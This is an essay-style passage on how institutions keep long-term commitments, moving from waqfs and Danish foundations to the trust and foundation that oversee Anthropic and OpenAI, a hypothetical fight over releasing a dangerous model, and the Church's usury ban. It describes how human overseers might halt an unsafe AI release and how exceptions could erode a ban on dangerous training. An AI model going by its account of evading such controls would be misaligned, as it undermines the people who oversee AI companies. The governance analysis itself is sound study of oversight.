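A waqf is an Islamic endowment. Its founder dedicated property, usually land or buildings, to a purpose such as running a school or a fountain, and often also provided for their family. A caretaker managed it under a judge's supervision, in principle forever. The economist Timur Kuran argued in a 2001 article, and later in his book *The Long Divergence*, that waqfs provided many of the Middle East's public services but adapted badly. Unlike a European corporation, a waqf had no legal personality and no general power to rewrite its rules or merge with others. If the founder had specified how many people a school should employ, the caretaker could not change the number.

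Kuran also explains why founders might have accepted such rigidity. Rulers who readily seized private fortunes were more reluctant to seize a waqf, because its property was sacred. In return for this security, wealthy families paid for public services. If the caretaker had been free to change how the property was used, a ruler could have pressured him to do so, which would have made the bargain less believable.

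Other historians describe a more flexible institution. In the Ottoman cash waqfs that Murat Çizakça has studied, founders endowed money for lending, although some jurists objected. Judges also let caretakers exchange one property for another or grant very long leases. Kuran accepts that people found ways round the rules but thinks these were costly and unreliable. I doubt rigidity alone decided what happened to these endowments.

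From 1826 the Ottoman government brought many large waqfs under a ministry, and neither strict nor flexible terms protected them.

### Foundations that own companies

Foundations control some of Denmark's largest businesses, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. Early studies found that foundation-owned companies performed about as well as companies with ordinary investors, although economists had expected them to be run slackly because nobody at the foundation owns the profits. To find out why, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied data on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies did better where the foundation kept more distance from their management, for example by having different people on the two boards. In 2018 Thomsen and three co-authors reported that Danish foundations were unusually stable owners and that their companies survived longer than others.

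The survival result is hard to interpret because founders usually give a foundation a company that has already succeeded. Comparing companies of the same age, size and industry helps, but it cannot account for what the founder knew about the company's prospects. A more convincing test would compare similar companies whose owners chose different successors for reasons unrelated to those prospects, such as having no children.

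A foundation with a controlling vote in a company can force changes to its board. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has about three quarters of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk but little more than a quarter of the shares, demanded a wider change of directors than the board would accept, and seven directors left. But the foundation wanted the company to recover faster from a commercial slump, so this is poor evidence that a foundation would use its votes to make a company give up profits.

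### For ever, for a fixed time, or for as long as seems useful

A founder also has to decide how long the steward should exist. Jaag (2026), in *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment*, compares three rules: perpetual life, a fixed end date, and open discretion, under which later boards decide whether to continue. If everybody shares the founder's aims and the rule does not change anyone's behaviour, discretion is never worse than the other two, because a board that is free to close can also choose to stay open.

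Perpetuity can be the better choice when a foundation depends on early work that nobody can specify in a contract. In Jaag's model, a manager first chooses how much effort, e, to put into building the organisation. This effort costs ce²/2 and adds ηe to the foundation's social value, but only if the foundation stays open. The manager personally receives a fraction α of that benefit. Conditions then turn out good, with probability p, or bad, in which case running the foundation has a negative direct value, z. A later board that shares the founder's aims sees the conditions but not the effort, and decides whether to keep the foundation open.

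Under perpetuity the manager chooses effort of αη/c. Under discretion the board closes the foundation in bad conditions, so the manager's work pays off only with probability p, and effort falls to pαη/c. Perpetuity's advantage is

(1 − p) × [z + (1 + p)(α − α²/2)η²/c].

Suppose c and η are both 1, p is 0.8, α is 0.5 and z is −0.6.

| | Perpetual life | Open discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's effort | 0.5 | 0.4 |
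| Expected benefit of effort | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Cost of effort | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Expected loss from running in bad conditions | 0.12 | 0 |
| Total, leaving out the direct value of good conditions | 0.255 | 0.24 |

Perpetuity wins by only 0.015. If running in bad conditions had a value of −0.7, discretion would win. With the original numbers, discretion also wins, by 0.045, if the board can see the manager's effort, because the manager would then raise it to 0.6, just enough to persuade the board to keep the institution open in bad conditions. Jaag shows that perpetuity can still win when effort is visible, but only under stricter conditions. A founder who can arrange for later boards to inspect the early work therefore has less reason to make the institution permanent.

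A fixed end date is better when later boards want to keep the foundation open for the salaries or the prestige, and its work eventually does more harm than good. Such boards would never close it. The founder should extend its life for as long as another year adds value, counting both the work done in that year and the extra early effort that a longer horizon encourages. This is a formal version of Michels's worry about officials.

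Julius Rosenwald, who made his money from the retailer Sears, Roebuck, followed that reasoning. He ordered his fund, which built schools for Black children in the segregated South, to close within 25 years of his death, and it closed after 16. In *Foundations can outlive their charitable missions*, the historian Thomas Adam (2026) cites Rosenwald with approval and contrasts his fund with the Hershey school, which began as a home for white orphan boys. The school now spends about $90,000 a year on each of its 2,100 pupils and still runs an annual surplus of more than $850 million.

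Founders may be starting to share this view. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Strategic Time Horizons* (2020) reports a survey of 150 philanthropic organisations, in which 44% of those founded in the 2010s had a limited life from the start, compared with none of those founded before 1980. The sample was not random, and the trend is probably exaggerated because most limited-life foundations from the 1950s would have closed by 2019 and could not have responded.

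In Jaag's model, a board can only close the foundation or keep it open. The model leaves out a danger that is important for AI commitments, which is that a board could keep the foundation open but quietly abandon its purpose. A closing date also lets anyone who dislikes a commitment know how long to wait. Such a date would suit a fund that helps workers through a period of rapid automation better than a body that guards against a danger with no known end.

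### What a trust could hold for AI

Money is the easiest thing to put in trust. A company that wanted to share an AI windfall with the public could give shares to trustees, with a formula for distributing the proceeds. It should hand over the shares before any windfall arrives. If it only promises to donate future profits, the trustees will have to get the money from the company when it has the most to lose by paying.

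A trust could also keep model weights and the records needed to use them. It would need an endowment of about $33 million for each $1 million of annual costs, assuming the trustees could earn 3% a year after inflation. The trustees would also need clear authority to destroy the weights. They may have only days to act if they learn that thieves are about to copy a dangerous model, and in both the Buck and Barnes cases the court ruled more than two years after the petition. The founder could let them delete the model with the agreement of a named outside body. An attorney general is unlikely to notice a corrupted file, so the founder could also pay an independent engineer to restore a model every year and publish the result.

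Third, a trust could hold a voting share in an AI company, as Anthropic's purpose trust and OpenAI's foundation do in different ways. The trustees could then replace directors who broke a safety promise. This would work only if the trustees learned of the breach and were willing to make the company poorer. The Danish evidence does not test that willingness.

A trust is badly suited to holding a promise to halt research, because such a promise needs a body that can bind several companies at once. A single company could, however, deposit its own shares with a trust and agree to forfeit them if it resumed the research. That might make its own promise more credible, provided a court would enforce the forfeiture and somebody could detect the breach.

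## The trust and the foundation that oversee Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given an outside body the power to choose company directors. Anthropic gave this power to a trust that owns a single share and has no claim on the profits, and OpenAI gave it to a charitable foundation that owns about a quarter of the business. Both bodies exist to hold the company to its public purpose when that purpose conflicts with profit.

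### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must also consider the people the company's conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus filed the day before it priced its shares.

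The public benefit corporation form mostly permits directors to consider more than shareholders' financial interests. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk bid so far above what advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors had a duty to sell even if they considered him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right owner.

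The public benefit corporation form gives outsiders very little. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, and anyone who owns that many is more likely to complain that the company gave up too much profit than too little. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the form does not make directors accountable to the public, and gave this as a reason for creating its trust.

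The other publicly traded public benefit corporations offer few lessons. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller. A company can also abandon the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, Musk's AI company, had dropped it by May 2024, about a year after its founding, without announcing it.

### One share and five trustees

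Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who designed it, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated purpose, which matches the company's own, rather than named beneficiaries. The trust owns Anthropic's only Class T share. It cannot sell the share, which pays nothing, but can use it to elect and remove directors.

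Anthropic's trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. When a term ends or a seat becomes vacant, the trustees consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, then vote on who should fill it. Morley and his co-authors present the short terms as a way to make trustees keep reassessing one another. The short terms also allow any three trustees to remove an awkward colleague within a year by declining to re-elect them.

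The trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably connected with their purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the work would clearly outweigh the benefit. It must also warn the trustees before taking certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post about the company's charter written shortly before the share offering, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

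*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, so they can only give advice and choose directors. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and focus on long-term matters, such as whether its leaders had good reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market.

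### Three directors or four

Press accounts disagree about how many of Anthropic's seven directors the trust chooses. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, and Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) put the number at four. Ortutay, writing for the Associated Press, puts it at three.

The two figures are compatible. The prospectus gives the trust a majority of the seats but adds that it "generally" has authority to fill them, and Ortutay describes an exception for one seat. The trust elects three directors alone, and shareholders elect three more in a vote the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay reports the founders are expected to control.

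Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee, which limits the trust's control of the board. Nasdaq, where the shares trade, normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. This exemption allows Amodei to serve, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies for it because of the trust's power over the board.

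This looks like a loss for the trust. Under the charter that loops described in early October 2026, the trust elected four directors, a majority, without anyone's consent. But it had filled all four seats only briefly. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, became the fourth trust-appointed director in April, and Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in October, which left three directors on each side, with the chief executive entitled to break ties.

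There is a reasonable case for some check on the trust. Without one, five people who answer mainly to one another could replace the leadership of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and they might be mistaken or captured too. But the check would be easier to defend if someone other than the founders held it, since the trust exists to oversee them.

### The founders' vote and the employees' vote

Anthropic's share offering closed on 20 November 2026. The sale totaled 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), including extra shares the banks bought under an option, and was worth about $93.5 billion at the offering price. The buyers acquired one of five classes of stock.

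| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% together | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

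Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They now hold them through a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote no matter how much more stock the company issues. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast those votes. If no four agree, the votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

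*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Since most of the founders are in their thirties or forties, the share could easily last 30 years. Power would become more concentrated as founders left. With three remaining, two could decide a majority of the general vote.

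When the founders' share goes, the board will divide into three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms. A hostile investor would then have to win elections in more than one year to take most of the seats open to shareholders. This is a sensible defence against a sudden takeover, but it also slows good changes. Unless the charter provides otherwise, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors of a staggered board only for misconduct or a similar cause. Much would therefore depend on whether the trust kept its separate power to dismiss the directors it had chosen.

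Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust until then.

Employees have a part in this through the new Class E stock, whose votes apply to specified protections, according to Popular AI. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that staff lose the stock if they leave for a competitor. Giving employees a vote could protect the mission, because many of them joined Anthropic for its attitude to safety and would notice if that attitude changed. It could equally protect the share price, because staff who own valuable Class A stock stand to lose money when the trust delays a product, although the Class E stock itself pays them nothing.

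### Who can change the trust

Anthropic and its lawyers published an outline of the rules for amending the trust in 2023. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time.

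Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and described the trust as an experiment. The company doubted it would get the design right the first time, so it wanted the trust to be hard to undo but to leave a way out if the trustees behaved badly.

Critics saw the same provision as a way for investors to override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post that drew attention to the problem, pointed out that the public could not judge the trust's strength without knowing how large a majority of shareholders this required. If the required majority was low, or if a few big investors could reach it together, the trust had power only as long as investors allowed it.

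The post's author also found the enforcement rules puzzling. Morley and his co-authors report that the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, can go to court to enforce the trust. An ordinary charity, by contrast, answers to an attorney general. If the trustees failed to act against a profitable but dangerous product, only the company and those shareholders would have a clear right to sue, and they would be making money from the product.

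Anthropic filed the trust agreement, the founders' agreement and a stockholders' agreement with its prospectus in October 2026, so lawyers can now examine the terms that critics had been guessing at for three years. But it redacted large parts of its commercial contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, but the targets are secret. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much money Anthropic would lose if its board held back a model and the company missed a target as a result.

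The trustees' own work is harder still to follow. They contributed a closing commentary of about two pages to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish annually. The public could judge far better whether the trustees had any influence from a yearly list of the matters they raised and the company's response to each.

### How independent are the trustees?

Unlike most people who oversee a company of this size, the trustees hold no shares in it, so they lose nothing directly if Anthropic's value falls. This removes the most obvious source of capture.

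Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, became a trustee in July 2026. He has had a long public career, does not need Anthropic's approval, and is used to making decisions that powerful people dislike. But Anthropic announced that he would also contribute to its economic research, and it is harder to discipline a company after working closely with its staff.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, moved further in that direction when he left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee, and his experience may make him a better executive. But his successors now know that a seat on the trust can lead to a senior job at the company. A trustee who hopes for such a job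 has a financial interest that a ban on owning shares does not remove. Anthropic could easily address this by making trustees wait several years before they can work for it.

Empty seats are the other weakness. Jason Matheny, one of the five original trustees, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with the research organisation he ran. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trust filled neither seat until June 2025, when it appointed Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. It therefore had only three of its five trustees for more than a year, while Anthropic was growing very quickly.

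After Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October 2026, the trust had four members and one vacancy. Only its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, remained from the original group. None of the four had made a career in AI safety research, as Christiano had. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems a fair description. Whether it is also a criticism depends on what the trustees have to do. A former central banker may be better than a computer scientist at standing up to a chief executive, but a trustee also has to recognise when a technical argument for releasing a model is weak.

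The turnover matters for a commitment that has to last for decades. Four of the five original trustees had left within about three years. If that pace continued, by the time a founder retired in 2050, the trustees would be many rounds of selection removed from the people Anthropic originally interviewed. Trustees choose their successors after hearing the company's views, so small preferences for agreeable candidates could add up, even if each choice was defensible.

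### OpenAI from nonprofit to capped profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, said it would try to benefit humanity without having to earn a financial return. Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations. Training the most capable models soon cost far more than that.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that its nonprofit controlled. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and billions more later. The capped-profit arrangement was one of the few serious attempts to promise a future AI windfall to the public.

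OpenAI's nonprofit board kept control of the business. Its directors had no duty to maximise investors' returns, most of them could not own shares in the business, and they could dismiss the chief executive by simple majority. Their formal powers were probably stronger than those of Anthropic's trustees today.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board used that power to dismiss Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision. They gave no detailed explanation to staff, Microsoft or the public.

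Microsoft quickly offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them had a large sum at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

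Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed the firing of Altman on a breakdown in trust between him and the board, and did not find that concerns about AI safety had prompted it. The firing was therefore not quite a test of whether overseers can stop an unsafe AI system. If the directors had been able to point to a specific danger, they might have kept more of the staff on their side.

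The case is better evidence about the limits of a legal right to dismiss somebody. No court or regulator overturned the board's decision, but the directors didn't have enough legitimacy to withstand the reaction to it. They gave way because the employees could take their knowledge elsewhere and Microsoft could pay them to do it. Those departures might have left the nonprofit in control of a company with hardly any staff.

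Some of this would be different at Anthropic. Employees who left for a rival would lose their Class E votes, and the company raised so much money in its offering that no single investor could immediately cut off its funding. But Class E stock has no economic value, so losing it would not deter anyone who had already decided to leave. Seven founders who controlled half the general vote and had the staff's loyalty could put the trust under much the same pressure.

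### What two attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have received shares and spent the proceeds on charity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

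OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake in the business, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that would give it more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

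OpenAI also abolished the caps on investors' profits. Whether that was bad for the public depends on how valuable the company becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps had allowed investors and employees to take the first $1 trillion, with everything beyond that going to the nonprofit. If the company ended up worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, whereas its 26% stake would be worth $130 billion. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the old rules and would get $1.3 trillion under the new ones, not counting the warrant. The old and new rules give the nonprofit the same amount if the company is worth about $1.35 trillion. The foundation therefore gets more if the company is modestly successful and much less if it becomes enormously valuable, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

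The attorneys general obtained stronger safety terms than public benefit corporation status alone would have provided. When a decision concerns safety or security, the directors of OpenAI's commercial company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance the two. The OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

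The main weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they often oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, a charity law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the final settlement is much stronger than the original plan, but worries that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not sit on the commercial board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, already met that condition. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, who attends the commercial board's meetings but cannot vote. He has the technical experience that Anthropic's trust now lacks. However, the two directors cannot outvote the rest of the foundation's board.

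The foundation has a financial conflict even where its directors do not. Almost all its wealth is in OpenAI, and it needs that wealth for its charitable work. If stopping a release cut the company's value by 5%, a stake worth $130 billion would lose $6.5 billion. That money could have paid for a lot of medical research, so conscientious directors will easily find reasons not to intervene. Anthropic's trust does not have this conflict because its share is worth nothing.

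Attorneys general, who hold no shares in OpenAI, can act for the public if the company breaks its agreement, though local politics could sway them, as in the Hershey case. Private challengers face more obstacles. Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, and in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued.

OpenAI may soon have public shareholders as well. In June 2026 it said it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus but a share sale "may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A listing would give many more people a reason to object whenever the foundation used its powers at the expense of the share price, though it would not in itself take away the foundation's right to choose directors.

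### If management wants to release a model its overseers think unsafe

Suppose managers at each company want to release a new model next week, but the overseers believe it could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The managers think the safeguards are adequate, and a competitor is about to release something similar.

Anthropic's trustees would first have to find out about a decision to sell access to a capable model. The advance-notice rights that loops describes cover transferring such a model, not selling access to it, so the warning would probably come from a director, an employee or one of the outside evaluators who now work inside the company. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to refer such a decision to the board.

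The trustees could advise against the release but not forbid it. The board could forbid it, because directors have authority over a company's managers even if the company's rules don't mention model releases. But the board could split, with the three directors whom only the trust elects wanting to stop the release and the three whom the founders effectively choose wanting to proceed.

| Seventh director | For stopping | For releasing | Result |
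|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trust's three | 4 | 3 | The board stops the release |
| Sides with management | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| Seat is empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides, if the tie rule from before the offering still applies |

If four directors agree, they could stop the release in an afternoon. If the seventh director sides with management, the trust can do little. It could replace its three directors with bolder people, but they would still have only three votes, and it could not remove the seventh without the nominating committee. The founders could not easily install their own candidate, since the trust makes the nomination. The seventh director may therefore be the most independent person on the board, and the trust should choose that nominee more carefully than any other. Leaving the seat empty would be worse than filling it with an imperfect candidate.

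OpenAI's process for stopping a release is shorter. An internal group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The foundation's safety committee can then order a halt without dismissing anyone or winning a vote on the commercial board. If its members already had the test results, they could order the halt in a day.

Oversight would be difficult if management resisted. The foundation could replace the commercial company's directors, who could dismiss Altman, but foundation directors who sit on both boards would have to act against their own colleagues, and perhaps against themselves. The attorneys general could go to court, but that would take weeks at best. A model released in the meantime might have done the damage, and if the company had published the weights, nobody could recall them.

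OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 after its own tests, so that decision does not show what would happen in such a dispute. At Anthropic, the board's safety and risk committee had only two members in October, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The trust had presumably appointed both. They could raise an alarm, but they would need the full board's support.

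Stopping the release would cost Anthropic's founders a great deal of money, but its trustees would lose none. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. A 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $1 billion, though they have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. The company might also miss one of Google's secret revenue targets. At both companies, the overseers would have to expect angry staff, a competitor advertising for recruits and, if they dismissed the chief executive, a repeat of what happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

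That expectation may be the largest obstacle, because it encourages overseers to save their power for an obvious crisis, when they might act too late. OpenAI's committee has an advantage here because it can halt one product without removing any managers. Anthropic could give its trust a similar power, such as the right to delay any release for 60 days if four of the five trustees agreed and published their reasons. That would be a serious delay in this industry, but most employees could accept it without threatening to leave. The trustees would also get some practice at overruling management before they had to do it with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

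## The Catholic Church and its monasteries

Anthropic's trust has already lost most of its original trustees. The Catholic Church has been replacing its leaders for nearly 2,000 years and has outlasted the Roman Empire and almost every other state it has dealt with.

Several things probably helped the Church last. Catholic priests in the West must be celibate, which makes it hard to turn a bishopric into family property, and cardinals have elected the popes since 1059. The Church also has members and property in so many countries that no single government can close it. French troops captured Pius VI in 1798 and he died a prisoner the next year, but the cardinals met in Venice and elected a successor. In 1870 Italy took Rome, the last of the territory that popes had ruled for more than a thousand years, and the Church carried on without it. For much of its history the Church could also rely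 on kings to suppress its competitors, which no AI steward should want. There is only one Catholic Church, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered most.

It is easier to check whether the Church's commitments lasted as well as the Church did. At least one very solemn commitment did not.

### The ban on lending at interest

The Church once forbade Christians to make any profit on a loan. "Usury" now usually means charging an extortionate rate, but medieval theologians used the word for anything charged beyond the sum lent, even at a low rate to a rich merchant. The legal historian John Noonan writes in *Authority, Usury and Contraception* (1966) that when the ban was at its strongest, in about 1450, a lender who merely hoped for a profit committed a mortal sin.

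Few AI pledges will have as much authority behind them as the Catholic Church's ban on usury. In 1139 a general council cut usurers off from "every consolation" of the Church, and in 1179 another denied Christian burial to people who lent openly at interest. Early in the fourteenth century a later council ordered that anyone who stubbornly denied that usury was a sin be punished as a heretic. Pope Alexander III refused a request from the archbishop of Palermo to relax the ban so that the archbishop could raise money to ransom captives.

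The ban covered only loans, however. An investor who shared the risks of a partnership could keep the profits. Someone could buy an annuity, paying a lump sum for a yearly income from a particular source of revenue. A lender could claim compensation for a loss he had actually suffered. Each had a respectable argument behind it, since none was a profit on the loan itself.

Lawyers could combine such exceptions. Under the "triple contract", which theologians were debating by about 1500, a merchant first put 100 florins into a trading partnership, where he might expect a profit of 12 florins a year. In a second contract he gave up part of that profit, and in return his partner guaranteed the 100 florins. In a third he exchanged the rest of his uncertain profit for a certain 5 florins a year. Each contract looked lawful by itself, but together they had the same effect as a loan at 5% interest.

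Bankers in Florence took a simpler approach and paid interest on deposits "at the discretion" of the bank, so they never formally promised depositors a profit. Noonan thinks many of these people were sincere Catholics who kept the parts of the rule they found reasonable, such as the ban on public pawnbroking, and ignored the rest. The clergy found this awkward. Antoninus, the archbishop of Florence, believed it was wrong to trade in the city's debt but thought preachers should avoid the topic. By the seventeenth century theologians had revised the rules so far that almost any modern credit transaction could comply with them.

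Pope Benedict XIV tried to restore some clarity in 1745, after a dispute about whether a type of contract was valid. In *Vix Pervenit*, a letter to the bishops of Italy, he confirmed that for a lender "any gain which exceeds the amount he gave is illicit and usurious", in the Catholic Herald's English version. This held even if the gain was moderate, or if the borrower was rich and meant to use the money profitably. He also attacked the "foolish" view that usury had become a question in name only. But he accepted that a lender might have a separate ground for asking for more, though he warned people not to assume that they always had one. He declined to rule on the contract that had started the dispute.

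In the nineteenth century, Roman officials told confessors not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate, provided they would obey any future ruling from the pope. No pope ever ruled against them, and the Church's 1917 legal code allowed the legal rate unless it was clearly excessive. Catholic Exchange quotes the *Catholic Encyclopedia* of 1912, which explained that the Church "permits the general practice of lending at interest" without asking whether the lender had lost anything. Catholic schools now invest for a return like everybody else, as Catholic Answers notes in *Did the Church Change Its Stance on Usury?*

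### Did the principle survive?

Some Catholics deny that the Church broke its word. In *Development or Reversal?*, a review in First Things of a later book by Noonan, Cardinal Avery Dulles argued that the Church originally condemned usury to stop the rich from exploiting the destitute. Lenders who later financed trade and industry had real expenses, risked losing their money, and gave up the chance to use it themselves. The Church let them charge for these things and still condemns exorbitant interest, so Dulles thought it had "clarified rather than overturned" its teaching. *Usury and Interest*, an article on the followers of Thomas Aquinas, likewise finds that later theologians remembered his condemnation of usury and were debating how to apply it.

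This argument defends the rule's purpose well but not the rule itself. Theologians in 1450 agreed unanimously that lenders could not charge for the risk of losing their money, and Benedict had expressly rejected the excuse that the borrower was rich, the rate moderate and the loan productive. Someone who cared only about protecting the poor might be fairly content with the change, but anyone who had relied on the rule as written would have been badly let down.

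Both men had something at stake. Noonan was writing while a papal commission was reconsidering the ban on contraception, and he wanted to show that the Church had already changed a rule with more authority behind it, the ban on usury. Three general councils had condemned usury, and none had condemned contraception. Two years later, Pope Paul VI kept the ban on contraception. The formal authority behind a rule evidently does not reliably predict how long it will last, although many Catholics have ignored the ban on contraception too.

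Exceptions could erode a pledge to stop dangerous AI research, as they did the usury ban. Suppose several governments prohibited training any model above a certain size. Companies might obtain exceptions for improving old models, training small models on the outputs of large ones, and combining several small models into one system. Each exception could be reasonable, yet together they could let companies lawfully build what the governments meant to prevent. An inspector who checks each exception separately will miss this, so somebody should check from time to time whether a company could reach the forbidden result through a series of permitted steps.

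### The secrecy of confession

The Church has done much better at keeping confessions secret. In 1215 another general council ordered that a priest who revealed a confessed sin should lose his office and do penance in a monastery for the rest of his life. Today a priest who directly betrays a penitent is automatically excommunicated, and only the Holy See can lift the penalty. Canon law makes no exception for saving a life or obeying a court. Some priests must have broken the rule undetected, but the Church has kept it largely free of exceptions for 800 years.

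| | Ban on interest | Secrecy of confession |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule forbids | Profit on a loan, but not on a partnership or annuity | Revealing what a penitent confessed |
| Who might notice a breach | The borrower, who wanted the money | The penitent, if the secret gets out |
| Personal penalty | Severe, but mainly for open usurers | Severe, for the priest |
| Cost to the Church of keeping it | High | Low for most of its history |

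Ease of detection explains less of the difference than one might expect. A priest who quietly passes on a secret may never be caught. Although both parties to an illegal loan also had reason to hide it, bankers left account books, and everyone in Florence knew roughly what they were doing. Severe penalties were not enough either, since usurers kept lending even though they risked being refused a Christian burial and believed they were risking their souls.

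Clarity probably helped the seal of confession last. A priest can obey it by saying nothing, and a breach is hard to disguise as something permitted. But the rule also required little sacrifice from the Church, which needed people to confess and could hardly expect them to if priests talked. The ban on interest restricted merchants, governments and the Church itself. Monasteries had profited from mortgages until a pope forbade the practice in 1148, and fifteenth-century popes banked with the Medici. The ban would have required more sacrifice from the Church than the seal did, and it failed. AI companies' pledges since 2023 have followed the same pattern.

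Since the Church's child abuse scandals, priests have come under more pressure to break the secrecy of confession. Several Australian states now require them to report abuse they hear about in confession, and Washington state passed a similar law in 2025, though a federal judge blocked it from applying to confessions. Bishops have generally told priests not to comply with such laws. This is strong evidence that a commitment can withstand pressure, but it also shows that an institution may keep a promise even when doing so harms people who never agreed to it.

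### Abbeys that lasted for centuries

Benedictine abbeys are a more useful model than the whole Church because there have been enough of them to calculate an average lifespan. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) found an average of 604 years for 133 abbeys for men in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. When the paper ignored the years before 1000, left out temporary closures, and counted an abbey that had closed and reopened as two, the average fell to 463 years across 150 institutions.

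| What happened to the abbey | Share | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| Outside forces closed it | 53% | 568 years |
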